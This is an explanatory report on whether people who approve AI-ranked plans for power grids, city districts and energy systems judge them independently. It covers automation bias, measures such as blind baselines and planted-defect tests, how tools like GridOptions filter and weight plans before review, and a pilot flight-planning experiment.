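# Do human reviewers of AI-ranked plans for cities and infrastructure exercise independent judgement?

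## What does it mean to judge a ranked plan independently, and how could one tell?

Planning software for power grids, city districts and other infrastructure can generate many alternative plans, score them, and pass a list to a person who must approve one. Such a list is a ranked planning output, whether the software has ordered the plans by score or only cut them to a shortlist. The reviewer is the person with authority to approve, amend or reject a plan. One reason for having a reviewer is that a person may catch the software's mistakes, but the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. Most research on how people treat automated advice comes from medicine, aviation and laboratory tasks, and little comes from the review of infrastructure plans.

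At TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, an operator checks every evening whether the next day's forecast flows of electricity would overload any line. If they would, the operator can take a remedial action, which is a change to how the grid is run that prevents the overload, such as reconnecting lines at a substation. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes software that searches the possible switching plans for the day and selects about 20 to 30 of them for the operator. Suppose one plan keeps every line well below its limit but requires switching at three substations, while another requires a single switch in the morning but leaves one line close to its limit. The operator has to choose, and may have information that the software lacked when it ran.

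Managers and engineers set the objectives beforehand. An objective is a quantity that the software raises or lowers as far as it can, such as cost or line loading, and its weight is the number that sets how much it counts in a plan's total score. The software then searches for plans, and the reviewer decides. The households, firms and solar parks connected to the grid live with the result but normally take no part in the decision, so their interests count only if the objectives reflect them or the reviewer considers them.

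The two plans in the example may both be Pareto-optimal, meaning that improving either one on one objective would make it worse on another. No calculation can show which is better until someone chooses weights for the objectives. Part of what looks like the reviewer's judgement may therefore have happened months earlier, when someone chose those weights.

### Levels of automation

How much the reviewer has left to do depends on how the plans are presented. PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, reproduces a revised version of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 automation scale. At the second level, a person asks the computer for options and selects among them. At the third, the computer suggests options, and at the fourth, it also proposes one of them. At the fifth, it chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves.

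An unranked shortlist of two dozen switching plans is at the third level, the same plans in order of score with the winner highlighted are at the fourth, and a single plan with an approval button is at the fifth. A reviewer given the unranked shortlist has to compare plans, or at least pick one, to finish the task, while a reviewer given a single proposal can finish in one click. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, noted that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, and here the activity changes from composing a plan to checking one.

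Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, place the Dutch tool in a mode they call AI-assisted full human control, in which the operator carries out every action. That operator can still approve the first plan on a list without assessing it, so the level of automation does not show whether anyone has judged the plan.

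### Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice while neglecting evidence against it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) uses the term to include cases where a person defers to the system even though independent judgement would have led to a different and correct conclusion. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error that can result: commission errors, where a person follows automated advice that is wrong, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

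A grid operator makes a commission error by approving the top plan even though the plan's own load table shows an overload at eight in the morning. Overlooking that a crew will be working at one of the substations, because no warning appeared, is an omission error. Omission errors are especially easy to make with ranked lists, because the scores leave out any consideration that nobody made into an objective, and the list looks just as complete without it.

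Anchoring is a related tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. In the pathology study, experts estimating the share of tumour cells in an image gave the software's estimate almost as much weight in their final answers as they gave their own earlier estimates. Because that result concerns numerical estimates, it applies to plans only by analogy. A reviewer might, for instance, judge every other plan by how far it departs from the first one on the list.

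Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) treats automation bias and algorithm aversion together, as core challenges for the use of AI in military and security settings. Considering them together is useful for plan review too, because a reviewer who rejects the software's plan out of dislike for software has examined the plan no more closely than one who approves it without scrutiny.

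### Independence is different from disagreement

Independent judgement here means an assessment based on the reviewer's own examination of the case. The assessment would change if the merits of the plans changed, but not merely because the software ranked them differently.

A reviewer can therefore approve every top-ranked plan and still be independent. For example, an operator might check the load tables every evening for a month, find no reason to object, and approve the top-ranked plan each time. A colleague might glance at the list and reject every fifth plan to look vigilant. The operator has exercised independent judgement, but the colleague has not, despite rejecting some of the software's recommendations.

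The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer approves the plan that the software scores highest or recommends. Organisations can compute it easily from their records, but it is a poor guide to independent judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, eight of which reported some form of agreement rate. They point out that the rate does not show whether people were right to agree. A high rate may mean that reviewers defer to the software, or that they independently reach the same good answer.

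Two reviewers can agree with the AI's ranking at nearly the same rate even if only one of them can tell sound plans from flawed ones. In an invented example, both approve 95 per cent of sound top-ranked plans, but the first also approves 95 per cent of flawed ones and the second only 19 per cent. The first reviewer's approval carries no information about the plan, because it is equally likely either way. The second reviewer's approval is evidence that a plan is sound, because it is five times as likely for a sound plan as for a flawed one. Yet if only two top-ranked plans in a hundred are flawed, their agreement rates are 95 and about 93 per cent, too close for anyone reading the records to notice the difference.

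An approval that merely follows the software may still add something. Philosophers have argued over a similar question, namely how a layperson should count experts who share an opinion. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that what he calls the non-independence principle, on which dependent opinions carry no extra weight, is not true in general. His argument has some force in plan review. An engineer who follows the software after studying its record for two years has contributed a judgement, though it is about the software and not the plan under review.

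### The blind baseline and the planted-defect test

The definition of independent judgement suggests two experiments. Researchers could change what reviewers know about the ranking while keeping the merits of the plans the same, or they could change the merits while keeping the ranking the same.

For the first experiment one needs a blind baseline: what comparable reviewers choose when they cannot see the software's ranking or recommendation. They should have the same plans, the same technical data and the same time, with the plans in random order and the scores removed. The influence of the ranking on the choice of some plan *k* is then

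> influence = P(choose *k* when the software visibly prefers *k*) − P(choose *k* in the blind baseline)

The second experiment is a planted-defect test. The experimenter puts a known flaw into a recommended plan, such as a switching step that overloads a neighbouring line, and observes whether reviewers find it. A blind group is useful here too, because some flaws are hard to find even without a ranking.

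The following figures are invented. In each case one reviewer sees the ranking and a comparable reviewer does not.

| | Ranking visible | Blind baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary cases: reviewer chooses the top-ranked plan | 90 | 60 | 30 points |
| 20 planted-defect cases: reviewer chooses the flawed plan | 10 (50%) | 4 (20%) | 30 points |

The 90 per cent agreement rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are rubber-stamping the ranking, because reviewers who don't see it pick the same plan 60 times in 100. The remaining 30 points are the ranking's net influence. That figure could combine 35 cases in which the ranking drew reviewers to the top plan with five in which it put them off, because some of them distrust software.

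The ranking's influence can also be measured as a share of the choices it could have changed. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance on AI as the probability that a person follows its recommendation when it differs from their own. This approach excludes the 60 shared choices. Blind reviewers chose differently from the AI in 40 ordinary cases, and if the ranking pushed nobody away from the plan it favoured, it changed 30 of those 40 choices, or 75 per cent. In the planted-defect cases it changed six of 16, or 37.5 per cent. By this measure, reviewers who saw the ranking resisted it more often when the plan was flawed, so they were still examining the plans at least some of the time.

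They nevertheless approved ten flawed plans, while the blind group approved four. Those six additional approvals are the clearest sign of automation bias in the example. The blind group's four must have some other cause, such as a flaw that was hard to see. The number of cases also matters. With 100 cases in each group, the influence could plausibly be between about 19 and 41 points. With only 20 in each group, a gap as large as ten against four would arise about one time in ten even if the ranking had no effect.

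Influence is not in general a fault, because it can be reasonable to defer to a better-informed source. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of a weather forecaster who puts the probability of rain at 60 per cent, which a sensible listener then adopts. The software may have compared thousands of grid configurations that no person could work through in an evening, and the 30 changed choices in ordinary cases may well have been improvements.

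Whether the ranking's influence does more good than harm depends on how often top-ranked plans are flawed and on the size of the gains and harms, none of which the influence figure measures. Suppose a share *q* of top-ranked plans is flawed, each changed choice in an ordinary case brings an average gain *g*, and each additional approval of a flawed plan does an average harm *c*. In the invented example the ranking changes 30 choices in 100 in both kinds of case, so it does more good than harm when (1 − *q*)*g* is greater than *qc*. If one top-ranked plan in 20 is flawed, the ranking helps as long as the harm from approving a flawed plan is less than 19 times the ordinary gain. That may be true for a district plan with slightly worse daylight, but it probably isn't for a switching plan that could cause a blackout.

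Even when deference is reasonable, it is not independent judgement. An organisation that wants good plans may be satisfied with deference, but one that relies on the reviewer as a second safeguard should be less satisfied, because a reviewer who defers will tend to fail in the same cases as the software.

The blind baseline hides the ranking but still shows reviewers the software's shortlist, so it cannot measure the effect of plans the software had already discarded. It can also miss anchoring, since a reviewer may reject the top plan and settle on a near copy of it. Computing the influence for groups of similar plans would help. A positive influence does not prove that the reviewer failed to think, because a high rank may lead the reviewer to study a plan more closely and find real merits in it.

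A test that plants defects in some plans also has to include sound plans, and to count both missed flaws and false alarms. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every plan. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats finding inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem, in which a person can make either kind of error.

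The pathology study comes close to having a blind baseline, though it concerns medical images rather than plans. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on the screen. In about 7 per cent of the assisted assessments, an expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one that agreed with the AI's. That percentage includes cases where the AI was right and this error could not occur, so the rate among cases where it could occur must be higher. But people change some answers anyway when they judge the same image twice, and without a group that repeated the task unaided, we cannot subtract that variation.

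The evidence on plan review itself is more limited. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the Dutch grid software with its operators, but they note that no test situation contained a poor recommendation.

### Other measures and their weaknesses

Most experiments do not use separate blind groups. They ask each participant for a first answer, then show the AI's advice, then allow a revision. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review worked in this way. The simplest statistic from such a design is the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to adopt the advice. Where answers are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

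> weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A planner who first proposes a height limit of 40 metres, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 55 has moved three-quarters of the way to the recommendation, which gives a weight of advice of 0.75. The ratio is undefined when the first answer equals the advice. It can also fall below zero or rise above one, and researchers often trim such values. It can't be applied directly when the reviewer picks one whole plan from a list.

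Switching measures also do not show whether the switch was wise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) stresses that one cannot infer anything about reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. The procedure may also change what it measures. Reviewers who must commit to an answer before they see the ranking have done some thinking of their own, which a reviewer in a normal planning office, who sees the ranking from the start, may never do.

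Measures of appropriate reliance also account for who was right. Two have become common since 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's advice, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the advice was wrong. A good reviewer scores high on both. A reviewer who always defers scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and one who never follows the advice has the opposite scores.

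Guo and colleagues object that ordinary definitions of appropriate reliance mix up two failings: following the AI too often or too seldom, and following it in the wrong cases. Their remedy is to compare actual performance with what an ideally rational person could achieve. Let *R* be the expected payoff of a rational person who sees the case and both recommendations, and *R*₀ the payoff from the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. Let *R*ᵐ be the best payoff anyone could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real reviewers did, and *B* the payoff the reviewers actually achieved. Then

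> reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀)
>
> discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

In an invented example, payoffs of 90 for *R*, 80 for *R*₀, 88 for *R*ᵐ and 78 for *B* give a reliance loss of 0.2 and a discrimination loss of 1.0. These reviewers follow the software about as often as they should, but on the wrong occasions, and end up slightly worse off than under the better fixed policy (78 against 80). Telling them to trust the software less would do little good, because they need help recognising which recommendations are bad.

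All such measures are hard to apply to infrastructure because they require a right answer, or at least an agreed payoff. A tumour percentage has a true value, but there may be no fact about which of two Pareto-optimal district plans is correct, only a choice of weights on which residents and developers differ. This is a strong argument for planting defects in plans, which creates at least some cases where everyone can agree that approval was a mistake. The choice of participants is a second difficulty. In the review, 20 of the 22 studies relied on novices, and half of the 22 acknowledged limits from using laypeople or tasks outside their expertise.

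An organisation can also record how long reviewers spend on each plan. If opening and reading the load table takes two minutes and a reviewer approves a plan after ten seconds, the reviewer has not checked the loads for that plan. Longer times are ambiguous, because the reviewer may be examining the plan, reading the software's justification for it, or answering the telephone. Experienced reviewers also work faster, so ranking reviewers by speed would penalise the people who know the grid best.

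Logs of what information reviewers open have a similar weakness. In the Dutch test, the researchers recorded three operators at work and compared their steps with the expected sequence. The operators departed from it only at the end, when they sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew the switching actions. Reviewers who leave information unopened may therefore know it already, and those who open it may not take it in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that successful monitoring depends on whether people can notice and distinguish the relevant cues, and lists poor interfaces, short presentation times and lapses of attention among the obstacles.

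## How do planning tools generate and rank alternatives, and what is settled before review?

A reviewer can only approve plans left after earlier rounds of selection. Engineers design those rounds, and each one removes plans the reviewer might have preferred. The Dutch grid tool is a good example to examine in detail because its developers have described the whole procedure.

### From all permitted switching plans to a table of 20 or 30

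The first version of GridOptions covered part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, with nine substations that operators can reconfigure. Inside a substation, lines and transformers connect to heavy metal conductors called busbars. Opening a switch called a busbar coupler separates two joined busbars, which changes the paths power takes through the surrounding grid. Engineers call the arrangement of connections a topology. A plan specifies one topology for each hour of the next day.

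Viebahn and colleagues set some limits in advance. No more than three couplers may be open at once, and every busbar must keep at least two lines or transformers. The software also drops any topology in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

For each remaining topology and each hour, the software calculates the load flow, which is the power each line would carry given the forecast supply and demand. It does this once with all equipment working (N-0) and again for the loss of each single component (N-1). A grid that passes the N-1 check can lose any one line without overloading another. To handle so many cases, the software uses the DC approximation, a simplified set of equations that ignores losses and treats the voltage as the same everywhere.

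This still leaves too many topologies to combine into day-long plans. A filter called Tetris selection keeps the topologies that stay within safe limits for the longest time. It takes the one with the longest run first, then turns to the hour that the fewest selected topologies cover, and repeats until every hour has enough. Stable topologies suit operators because every change means switching work. But a topology that relieves the evening peak better than any other has only a short run if it would overload a line at noon, so the filter may drop it before the software has compared any complete plans.

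The software then scores plans on five objectives, all of which it tries to keep low:

- line loading with all equipment working
- line loading after the worst single failure
- the number of times in the day when the topology changes
- the number of open couplers
- the amount of switching needed to get from one topology to the next

The software draws many sets of weights for these objectives at random, rather than using a single set that someone has chosen. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to one.

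For each set of weights, it searches for the best plan as a navigation system searches for the shortest route. Each combination of a topology and an hour is a point on a map, and the length of each link from one hour to the next is the weighted sum of the objectives. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds the shortest route through the day. Suppose that loading adds 5 an hour in topology X and 2 an hour in topology Y, and that switching from X to Y adds 4. Over three hours that begin in X, staying in X totals 15, while switching after the first hour totals 5 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 13, so the best plan includes the switch. If the weight on switching doubles, the plan with the switch totals 17, and the best plan is to stay in X.

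The software keeps several of the best routes for each set of weights and adds every topology that could stay in place all day. It then clusters plans that use the same topologies, regardless of when the switches happen, and groups the clusters by the substations they affect. From each group it takes the best plan on each objective, the plan with the best average across objectives, and a few plans with the fewest changes during the day. With four or five groups, as is usual, the list has about 20 to 30 plans. Using the average is itself a choice to weight the objectives equally.

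Only the remaining plans go through a full AC load-flow calculation, which accounts for voltages and losses. TenneT runs it on the commercial simulator it uses in daily operations. The operator then sees a table that shows, for each plan and hour, the highest line loading before and after a failure, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. The table has no overall score, but an operator who sorts it by one column in effect ranks the plans on one objective.

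### The fixed shortlist

In TenneT's first deployment, the software searched for plans offline, using a large set of past days. Each evening it ran only the full load flow for a fixed shortlist and displayed the results. Running this whole procedure every evening took too long, and Viebahn and colleagues also worried that two dozen new plans a day could overload the operators, who must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can apply it. The developers expected to update the shortlist perhaps once a month, after evaluating new plans with the operators.

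Under this arrangement, the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list. The arrangement also changes when people exercise judgement. An operator who helped to assess a plan at the monthly update, with time to study it, may need only a minute to approve it one evening. A test of independent judgement that covers only the evening choice would miss the earlier assessment.

### How the weights decide the winner

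A tool that outputs a single ranking has to fix the weights, which GridOptions leaves open. In the following invented example, three plans have scores for cost, emissions and disruption, and higher scores are better. The last three columns show each plan's total under three different sets of weights, each given in the order cost, emissions, disruption.

| Plan | Cost | Emissions | Disruption | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
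|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | **0.67** | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 | **0.66** | 0.62 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.62 | **0.69** |

Plan A's total in the first case, for example, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.67. None of the three sets of weights looks unreasonable, yet each puts a different plan first. If the weight on disruption stays at 0.2, plan B overtakes plan A once the weight on cost falls below about 0.46, so moving less than 0.05 from cost to emissions changes which plan comes first. If every combination of weights were equally likely, plan C would come first about 44 per cent of the time, B 29 per cent and A 27 per cent.

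Some good plans cannot rank first under any weights. Suppose plan D scores 0.65 on cost and 0.6 on both emissions and disruption. It is Pareto-optimal and has no weak point, so a reviewer might well prefer it as a compromise. But the average scores of plans A, B and C are about 0.67 on cost, 0.6 on emissions and 0.63 on disruption, at least as good as D's on every objective. So whatever the weights, at least one of those three plans has a higher total than D. A tool that keeps only the top-ranked plan for each set of weights will never show D. GridOptions reduces this problem by keeping several plans for each set.

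### Ranked lists from a tree search

*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that ranks its proposals. It adapts AlphaZero, a method known for mastering chess and Go. When a power line nears its limit, the software simulates a switching action and then the actions that could follow it, building a tree of possible sequences. A neural network trained on earlier searches guides the search towards promising branches. The operator receives the top results as a ranked list, can test each in a load-flow simulation, and confirms one.

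The developers shortened the list of possible actions before their method began its search. Their simulated grid of 118 substations allowed 72,958 switching actions, too many for the method to handle, so they kept the 2,000 that a simpler search had chosen most often. This step is likely to remove actions that help only in rare emergencies, and the operator cannot restore them through careful review.

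Their experiments also give some indication of how reliable the top ranking is. An automated version that always took the neural network's first choice kept the simulated grid running for 50 per cent of the time steps. When it simulated the network's top 25 choices and took the best, the figure rose to 65 per cent. In another test, the developers combined switching with redispatch, which means changing how much power stations produce and is usually expensive. The top switching action was the best one to combine with redispatch in only 65 per cent of cases. No human reviewer took part in these tests, but they suggest that a reviewer who knows of one relevant consideration that the ranking omits may often have good reason to choose a lower-ranked plan.

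*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that gave operators a setting between 0, for redispatch only, and 1, for switching only. At 0.25, the plans used about 3 per cent as much switching as the switching-only plans, and 96 per cent as much redispatch as the redispatch-only plans. At 0.5, the figures were 57 and 20 per cent. The amount of switching was not proportional to the setting, so an operator who can see and adjust such a weight may still misjudge its effect.

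### Sets of Pareto-optimal plans

Some recent tools present a range of trade-offs instead of a single score. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) computed every Pareto-optimal plan for one heavily congested day on part of the Dutch grid, within fixed limits on switching and open couplers. Their objectives were the worst line loading after a failure, the largest number of open couplers, the number of changes, and the hours spent away from the standard topology, in which all couplers are closed.

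The method treats consecutive hours with the same topology as one block. Because operators want few changes, there are few enough ways to divide a day into blocks that a computer can check them all. This took less than three minutes once the load flows had been calculated.

The 163,807,652 Pareto-optimal plans had only 83 distinct combinations of scores, so on average about two million plans shared each combination. Plans with the same scores are equally good on the four objectives but not necessarily for the operator, since they may involve different substations and therefore different crews. Someone still has to decide which of them to display. GridOptions handles this by grouping plans according to the substations they affect.

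*Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) presents a faster but less exhaustive tool, which planners at two European grid operators are evaluating. It sorts plans into 552 cells by how many lines they disconnect, how many substations they split and how many connections they move. The tool compares plans only within the same cell, so a complicated plan cannot replace a simple one that performs slightly worse.

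In one of their test cases, the grid began with 2,637 megawatts of overload, summed across its lines. The best plan cut this to 905 megawatts by splitting two substations and disconnecting two lines. Another plan cut it to 918 megawatts by only disconnecting two lines. The authors expect operators to prefer the simpler plan, because each extra switching action carries some risk and the 13-megawatt difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors. A list ranked by overload would still put the more complicated plan first.

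The time available also affects what reaches the reviewer. German planners have about 45 minutes for this stage and Belgian planners aim to finish in under 30, so the authors gave their software 15 minutes, including time to load the grid data. In one test, 133 plans passed the final load-flow check, so a planner with half an hour left would have about 14 seconds to review each one.

### City layouts

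Layouts for city districts usually come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices lead to a high reward. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, applied it to communities of about four square kilometres in Beijing. The software places one facility at a time in an order that the developers fixed, beginning with hospitals and schools and ending with offices, shops and open space. It receives a reward only when the layout is complete:

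> reward = α × Service + Ecology

*Service* measures how many kinds of facility residents can reach within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle, and *Ecology* measures how well parks and green space cover the area. α is the weight on service. For new districts, a second stage turns some boundaries between plots into roads. Training on one community produces more than a million layouts, and a planner may see one or two of them.

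The developers also produced a plan for a service-oriented community, with α set to 2 and more facilities required, and one for a green community, with α set to 0.5 and more parks required. The service-oriented plan scored 0.71 on service and 0.60 on ecology, and the green plan scored 0.43 on service and 0.89 on ecology. Because the developers changed the weight and the requirements together, the effect of the weight alone cannot be determined from these scores.

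*Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that plans the land around metro stations in Shanghai. For each plot, it chooses a use and a floor area ratio (total floor space divided by plot area). The authors gave density a weight of 0.5, metro use 0.25, feasibility (avoiding demolition and rebuilding) 0.2, and diversity of land use 0.05.

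A reviewer who saw only these weights, and not the scales of the scores, would underestimate how far one objective dominated what the software was maximising. In the plan for Xintiandi, a station in central Shanghai, the density score was about 1.70, while the other three scores were between 0.2 and 0.9. Density therefore supplied 82 per cent of the plan's total score of 1.04. Office density alone supplied about 80 per cent, although its weight was only 0.25.

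Yang and colleagues then asked a panel of 19 people to set the weights. The panellists had backgrounds in transport and land-use planning, and about a quarter were practitioners. For Xintiandi, they weighted density at 0.23, diversity at 0.27, metro use at 0.22 and feasibility at 0.28. The software produced a very different plan, with a density score of 0.22.

Based on the published scores, this plan appears not to have been the best available, even under the panel's own weights. The study's original plan scored at least as high on all four objectives, and its total under the panel's weights would be 0.79, against 0.43 for the plan the panel received. Unless the two runs used different scales or constraints, the software had already found a better plan and failed to find it again. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee the best solution, and a reviewer who sees only one result cannot tell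 that the software missed a better one.

### Energy plans of nearly equal cost

Models of national energy systems usually look for the cheapest mix of power stations, storage and transmission lines that meets demand. The cheapest plan may be only slightly cheaper than one that looks quite different. Modelling to generate alternatives is a family of methods for finding those other plans. As *G-ORACLE* (2026) explains, it considers every feasible plan whose cost lies within a set margin of the lowest:

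> cost of plan ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest possible cost

If the cheapest system costs €100 billion and the margin ε is 5 per cent, any workable system that costs up to €105 billion qualifies. The modeller can keep that ceiling and have the software find the plan with the least onshore wind, then the one with the fewest new power lines, and so on. These plans mark the limits of what is possible at nearly the lowest cost.

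In many of these models, a blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of imported fuels made with electricity, uses this property to generate many designs between the extremes. It warns that other versions of the method often yield only a few plans and can miss important ones. Blending does not work for switching plans, because a coupler is either open or closed.

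The method is useful for review because it allows for goals that nobody put into the model. A minister who wants to spare a particular landscape can choose a plan for that reason and know that it costs at most 5 per cent more. There seem to be many such plans to choose from. *G-ORACLE* cites work by Neumann and Brown on Europe's power system, which found a technologically diverse range of renewable designs close to the lowest cost. Someone must still choose the margin and decide which of the many qualifying plans to show.

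### What a reviewer of the final list cannot see

The discarded plans are the hardest to judge because a list doesn't show what is missing from it. Groeneveld and colleagues could measure what was missing by comparing the complete set with the results of an evolutionary algorithm, a common type of search that repeatedly alters and recombines plans and keeps the best ones. After 30 minutes, the most successful version of the algorithm had found nine of the 83 Pareto-optimal combinations of scores. Every plan it found left at least one line overloaded after a failure, while the complete set included a plan that removed all such overloads with a single change of topology during the day. An operator who saw only the algorithm's list could have checked each plan carefully and still wrongly concluded that switching could not solve the problem.

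Planning tools can also discard plans for reasons unrelated to their merits. In one test by Westerbeck and colleagues, only 16.9 per cent of the plans that looked promising under the simplified equations passed the full check. Many of the others failed because the calculation did not converge on an answer, which can mean that the voltage would collapse but can also result from faulty data or a poor starting guess. If the simplified equations wrongly rule out a sound plan, nobody finds out, because that plan never reaches the full check.

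The weights are easier to disclose, but many are embedded deep in the software. In the same tool, a plan's score worsens by one point for each megawatt of overload, by 50 points for each line that a failure would overload, and by 200 points for each line overloaded in normal operation. These figures reflect a judgement about how dangerous different overloads are. The authors say the formula is likely to change as grid operators evaluate the tool. A planner who sees only the resulting plans would have trouble working out these weights.

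Planning tools can omit many objectives and constraints. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on switching plans and finds that the usual optimisation methods can directly handle only four. The other ten include short-circuit currents, staff availability, equipment wear and the order in which operators must throw the switches.

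Sometimes an objective is left out because the method cannot handle it. TenneT wanted to limit switching operations between successive topologies, but the exact algorithm of Groeneveld and colleagues cannot include that objective, because it depends on pairs of topologies and the algorithm evaluates each block separately. In city planning, Zheng and colleagues left out hundreds of practical planning rules in most of their experiments, as well as land ownership and gentrification, though they argue that their method could accommodate these. Most members of the Shanghai panel praised the density and design of the plan made with the panel's own weights. Some objected that it ignored the district's history and could have suited any station, and others that dense office blocks would make the streets hotter and leave too little shade.

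A reviewer who notices such an omission may not find an option on the list that corrects it. In a 12-hour case that Gardner and colleagues ran on a model of the German grid, the software's plan required 76 switching actions. They cut this to ten by holding some hours fixed and editing one substation by hand, which made the plan's score only 0.2 per cent worse. The edited plan was not among the options the software could choose from. The developers did this as a demonstration and did not test it with working operators, but it shows that permission to amend a plan can matter more than a longer list.

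The tools usually score plans against a single day's forecast, as if it were certain. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data are usually flawed and suggest checking plans afterwards against real measurements. In a similar test in simulation, Fuxjäger and colleagues made switching plans for one forecast and then changed the wind, in some cases by 10 per cent everywhere and in others by 25 per cent in opposite directions in the east and west. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small number made it much worse, causing overloads that Fuxjäger and colleagues call potentially disastrous. A reviewer could not have identified those actions from the original scores. Some energy modellers address the problem before review by repeating the search for several historical weather years and keeping only the designs that stay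 close to the lowest cost in all of them.

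## What happens when professionals review computer-generated plans?

The controlled experiment closest to reviewing an infrastructure plan comes from aviation. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights with thunderstorms ahead. Some pilots had to draw new routes themselves, and others could get them from a computer. In one of the four cases the computer's route was poor, so that case is close to a planted-defect test.

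Replanning a flight has much in common with the evening check on the Dutch grid. A route has to balance safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort, it depends on a forecast, and there are too many workable routes to compare by hand. The experiment tests professionals on plans from their own field, but not on plans for infrastructure.

### Three versions of one tool

The pilots worked with two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, the current weather, a forecast for an hour ahead, and the jet routes, which are fixed airways between named navigation points. The other listed arrival time, flight time, remaining fuel and distance for up to four routes side by side. All the pilots had access to the same data, but the three versions of the tool differed in how much of the planning the computer did.

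In the first version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points one at a time, and the software calculated the fuel and arrival time and recommended altitudes. The second version added a route finder. The pilot set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the software returned the shortest route within those limits. The third version had both functions and also suggested a route at the start, using limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The experimenters told pilots in this group that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop another.

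Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each version. The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 commercial hours. Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training, and the pilots thought aloud as they worked. All 30 did the same four cases in the same order.

### Four flights

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route or, in Cases 2 and 4, one that passed the storm on the same side. It also shows how many explored more than one direction by producing routes on the screen.

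| Case | Chose computer's route: drew own | Chose it: could ask | Chose it: received it | Explored several directions: drew own | Explored: could ask | Explored: received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | 2 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio (poor suggestion) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

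In Case 1, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across the planned route and rose above the aircraft's maximum altitude. All 30 pilots went round the northern end. Nearly everyone who had seen the computer's route flew it. That route saved fuel by turning towards the destination early, close to the storm. Six of the ten pilots who drew their own routes stayed farther north.

The gap between two and nine is partly expected, because many northern routes were possible and a pilot drawing one had little reason to match the computer's exactly. It is more informative that most of the pilots who drew their own routes stayed farther from the storm and talked about the forecast being wrong while drawing them. Layton and colleagues considered all the northern routes reasonable, so neither choice was a mistake. Case 1 is evidence that the tool changed what pilots chose, but it doesn't show whether they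 chose worse.

The computer's help was more clearly useful in Case 2. The pilots could fly north or south of a line of storms. The southern end looked smaller on the map, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind display.

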